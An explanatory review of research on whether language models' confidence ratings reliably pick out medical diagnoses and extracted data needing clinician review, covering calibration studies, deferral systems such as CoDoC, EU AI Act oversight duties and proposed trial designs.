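A missed blood clot in the lung can kill a patient, whereas a mistaken refund costs the shop $60. When a single error can do such serious harm, a few failures cause most of the damage, so average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. Rare failures are also hard to count. A hospital that checked 3,000 accepted cases and found no errors could still have a true error rate of one in a thousand.

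Confirmed answers are scarce too. In one set of British breast-screening records, 414 of 25,856 women had cancer, and identifying them took 39 months of follow-up. The reference answers may also be wrong. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that a manual review of radiation oncology records found about 7.5% of the routinely recorded values to be inaccurate. A perfect system measured against those values would appear wrong about 7.5% of the time.

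### Exam questions and images

Much of the clinical evidence comes from exam questions, which have agreed answers. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties, then asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. The average calibration error was 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 and 13 for GPT-4o.

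These errors are small partly because the models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly. They are also averages across subjects. Calibration error was 4 points on skin conditions and 14 on social and preventive medicine, though some of that difference is due to chance, since each specialty had 100 questions.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, also measured how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. They tested nine older models on 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. For GPT-4o, the strongest model, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability, the probability the model gave to the letter of its answer. Their figures imply that the best cut-off on stated confidence would accept about 62% of GPT-4o's answers,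 of which 95% were right. The best cut-off on token probability would accept about 72%, of which 98% were right. Both cut-offs would probably do slightly worse on new questions, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same questions.

Stated confidence can be less reliable when models read medical images. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three older models on X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 90% confidence for nearly every image. GPT-4o was more confident on average when it was wrong (65%) than when it was right (56%).

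### Stated confidence and repeated sampling

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same 94 multiple-choice cases. Each model answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers also combined the methods by multiplying an answer's share of the 20 samples by its average stated confidence. If 12 of the 20 samples choose one diagnosis with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 0.6 × 80 = 48. The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

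| Model | Accuracy, first answer | Stated confidence, first answer | Agreement among 20 answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Sampling clearly helped only for Gemini, whose stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. For the other three models, the differences are well within the margin of error, and a single rating takes a twentieth as many calls. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first column of AUROC figures is for the model's first answer, while the other two are for the answer with the most support.

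Confidence estimated from repeated sampling can also be too high. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models on problems where a familiar pattern of reasoning leads to the wrong answer. The models' repeated answers agreed far more often than they were right, as one would expect when every sample makes the same mistake.

### Emergency diagnoses

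In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic agent called Decision2Care, which has to gather its own evidence, and tested it on the records of 546 emergency admissions. The software gives the agent's model multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, such as which test to order next, and the model returns a probability for every option rather than writing text. After the work-up, the software also prompts the model for the probability that the diagnosis is right.

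This single probability had an AUROC of 0.83. For comparison, Bao and colleagues ran a conventional language-model agent five times per case and measured how often its diagnoses agreed. This agreement had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the model. Five runs over all the admissions cost $103 to $399, while Decision2Care cost $1.31. The agents differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence method.

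With a cut-off of 0.70, Decision2Care kept 269 cases and sent the other 277 to a clinician. It was right in 265 of those it kept (98.5%). But 130 of the 269 were appendicitis, which it always diagnosed correctly. Among the other diseases, it kept 35% of cases and was right in 97% of those. With the same cut-off, a hospital with less appendicitis would therefore send a larger share of cases to clinicians and see a higher error rate in the cases the system kept.

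Each of the four errors the agent kept came after a single imaging report raised its confidence above the cut-off. Without that report, the agent reached the correct diagnosis in three of the four cases. In one of those three, the scan showed bleeding after an operation. The agent diagnosed the bleeding, but the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation, so whether this counts as an error depends on which of the two the hospital wanted to know.

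How much the 277 referrals improve accuracy depends on how often clinicians diagnose them correctly. The published counts imply that the agent was already right in 76% of them. In an earlier study that Bao and colleagues cite, four physicians correctly diagnosed 78% of a random sample of similar cases. If clinicians got 78% of the referrals right, reviewing half of all cases would raise overall accuracy only from 87% to 88%. If they got 95% right, it would rise to 97%. The physicians in the earlier study worked from records, and clinicians who can examine the patient may do better.

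Cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for clinicians. *AI-guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* describes a screening method by Verboom and colleagues in which software decides only when it is certain, and radiologists read the remaining 61.9% of exams. Verboom reports in AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists made more mistakes on the exams where the software was uncertain.

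### Review rates on patient records

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of review rates at a fixed error level. The study used the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of drugs, GPT-5-mini decided whether the patient had started a new line of therapy and gave a score from 0 to 10 for how likely a clinician was to agree. A patient's record counted as wrong if any of these decisions was wrong.

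| How the next records for review are chosen | Records reviewed to leave 5% of patients wrong |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Least support from clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

Stated confidence saved about a quarter of the reviews that random selection needed. The better method ignores the model's rating and counts what clinicians decided in similar cases. Suppose clinicians have reviewed eight patients who paused a pair of drugs and later resumed them, and counted a new line in two. The method estimates the chance of a new line as (2 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 30%. If the model now claims a new line, the starting estimate that it is wrong is 70%. The method then adds its record on such claims:

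chance of error = (claims overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (claims checked + 4)

If clinicians have checked three of these claims and overturned two, the estimated chance of error is (2 + 2.8) ÷ 7 = 69%. The starting estimate counts as much as four checked cases, so it matters less as reviews accumulate. The method scores a patient by multiplying the confidence scores for all decisions about that patient, which assumes that errors are independent.

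Counting works well here because the errors are concentrated in certain types of change. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9% of all changes but 34% of the model's errors. A fairer test of stated confidence would correct it separately for each type of change, using the same past decisions. The study is also a simulation that assumes every review produces the right answer. Oni and colleagues repeated it on 100 groups of patients, but drew every group from the same 136 patients, so results at another hospital could differ by more than they varied across the groups.

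Two studies of data extraction show that low confidence ratings may be of little help in finding errors. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), agents extracted 804 results from cancer publications and gave low or medium confidence to 63. People corrected those 63 and some high-confidence results that a separate check had flagged. The 21 errors that remained must all have been among the high-confidence results. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), reviewers upheld 35 of a model's 40 least confident decisions and all 24 decisions picked at random from the rest. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

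### When cases in use differ from test cases

Unlike exam questions, patient records may lack the facts needed for an answer. Bao and colleagues tested how this affects Decision2Care by changing the evidence available to it while keeping its cut-off the same.

| Evidence | Accuracy, all cases | Cases kept | Accuracy, kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 86.5% | about 50% | 98.5% |
| No patient history | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% |
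| Decisive results replaced by normal ones | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% |

When evidence was missing, the agent referred more cases and stayed accurate on those it kept. Misleading evidence was more dangerous. The agent referred nearly everything, but its error rate on the cases it kept rose from under 2% to 16%. A conformal guarantee would not have prevented this, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples used for calibration.

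Other models are worse at noticing that evidence is missing. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, off-the-shelf models scored at most 6% for recognizing diagnostic uncertainty in hospital records, and models with further training scored 59% to 66%. Models given the option to abstain don't always use it well either. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-14B abstained on 22% of medical questions when allowed to, and its accuracy fell from 48% to 37%. If that score counts an abstention as wrong, the model was right on about 48% of the questions it answered, so it was no more likely to abstain on questions it would have got wrong than on those it would have got right.

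A signal may also weaken in another language. Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probabilities for the small model Phi-3-Mini had an AUROC of 0.71 on the American exam and 0.56 on the mainland Chinese exam.

### CoDoC

Before language models took on medical work, researchers had studied when a medical system should defer to a clinician. The best-known example is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which Google and DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works with an existing image classifier that gives each scan a score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). CoDoC uses only this score, not the scan itself. It learns from past cases, which record the score, a clinician's opinion and the confirmed outcome, at which scores the clinician is more accurate than the classifier.

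In the preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) derive the deferral rule from sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom a test identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 2% of women with cancer and 3% of healthy women have scores in a range where the classifier always reports cancer. Radiologists would catch 80% of those cancers and clear 90% of those healthy women. Deferring to them would therefore lower sensitivity by 2% × 20% = 0.4 percentage points and raise specificity by 3% × 90% = 2.7 percentage points. CoDoC defers if the gain outweighs the loss under weights the hospital chooses.

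When there are few confirmed cancers, one or two patients can change which range of scores looks best. CoDoC therefore smooths the past cases into continuous curves before it compares the classifier with the clinicians. On a set of American mammograms with only 26 cancers for tuning, smoothing worked better than searching directly for the best cut-offs. On larger sets, the two approaches gave nearly identical results.

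British screening normally uses two readers, and sometimes a third to settle disagreements. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), written by CoDoC's developers, reports that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing any cancers that this workflow caught, and cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. The specificities in the preprint, 96.1% for the usual workflow and 96.9% with CoDoC, imply a reduction closer to 20%.

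In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved only three of five commercial classifiers. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues let it learn from the test cases themselves, which should have inflated its results, but it still gained almost nothing. Those classifiers were so much better than the radiologists that deferring to the radiologists would have helped for almost no range of scores. A hospital can run the same test on its own records before paying for a referral system.

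All of these results come from old records. The clinicians had made their decisions without CoDoC, so the studies can't show how they would read a stream of cases selected for difficulty. Dvijotham and Cemgil say the work is theoretical and was not done in clinical settings.

### Research since CoDoC

No prospective trial of CoDoC appears to have followed. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey, still describes it in terms of its original tests. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) add a third choice, where the system refers a case to the clinician and also gives advice. They report better results than ordinary deferral. They also describe their work as the first to test learned deferral on real medical images with human readings, which is hard to reconcile with CoDoC's use of historical readings.

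The nearest prospective evidence comes from a breast-screening trial that used a simpler rule. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, enrolled 31,301 women in Spain. Radiologists read every exam in the usual way, and in parallel the trial applied a strategy in which no human read the exams that software rated low-risk. The strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The software rated the risk of cancer and was not trained to predict when a radiologist would do better. Because it was an image classifier, the result supports selective reading in general more than it supports relying on language models' stated confidence.

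### Insurance, law and infrastructure

*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurers with large volumes of claims. It extracts facts from claim documents, filters out those with confidence below 0.7 and helps staff choose which claims to check. The paper proposes this use of confidence but does not measure how many errors the cut-off catches. The prototype is also designed to count how often documents fit none of the known types, and to recommend a new template when an unfamiliar type exceeds 5% of the volume. This is a useful warning that the documents have changed, and it does not require confirmed answers.

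The medical figures don't apply to legal work or to running a power grid. Lawyers may disagree about the right answer, and a grid operator may have only seconds to respond. An organization in either field would have to measure the error rate among accepted cases and the success of its own reviewers.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

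These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't mention confidence figures, and displaying one does not by itself meet these requirements. An accurate figure could help a clinician interpret a diagnosis, but it would not let her reverse a decision or stop the system. An inflated figure could strengthen the automation bias she is supposed to guard against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the law divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organizations that use it.

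*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests ranging from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a screen displays the agent's confidence, but only an experiment could show whether clinicians who read it catch more errors.

### What a prospective trial would have to measure

A trial should compare ways of choosing cases for review while keeping the number of reviews the same. In one group of patients, clinicians could review cases chosen at random. In a second, they could review the cases where the agent's stated confidence was lowest, without seeing that confidence. In a third, they could review cases chosen the same way, but with the confidence shown. Comparing the first two groups would show the value of selecting cases by confidence, and comparing the last two would show how seeing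 the confidence affects clinicians' judgement.

Trials should measure harm to patients as their main outcome, including patients whose cases nobody reviewed. Breast-screening trials measure this by counting cancers that appear between screening rounds. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading* (2026) reports on a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, in which the rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. Such rare outcomes require large trials. If 1.5% of accepted diagnoses are wrong, as in Bao and colleagues' test, a trial would need about 7,700 accepted cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%.

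As in the shop's test on its own staff, the researchers would have to record how many errors reviewers catch, how much correct work they reject and how long each review takes. They should report these results separately for each disease and hospital, since good results on a common condition can hide failures on a rare one. They would also have to check a random sample of accepted cases throughout the trial, so that they notice if the patients or the agent change.
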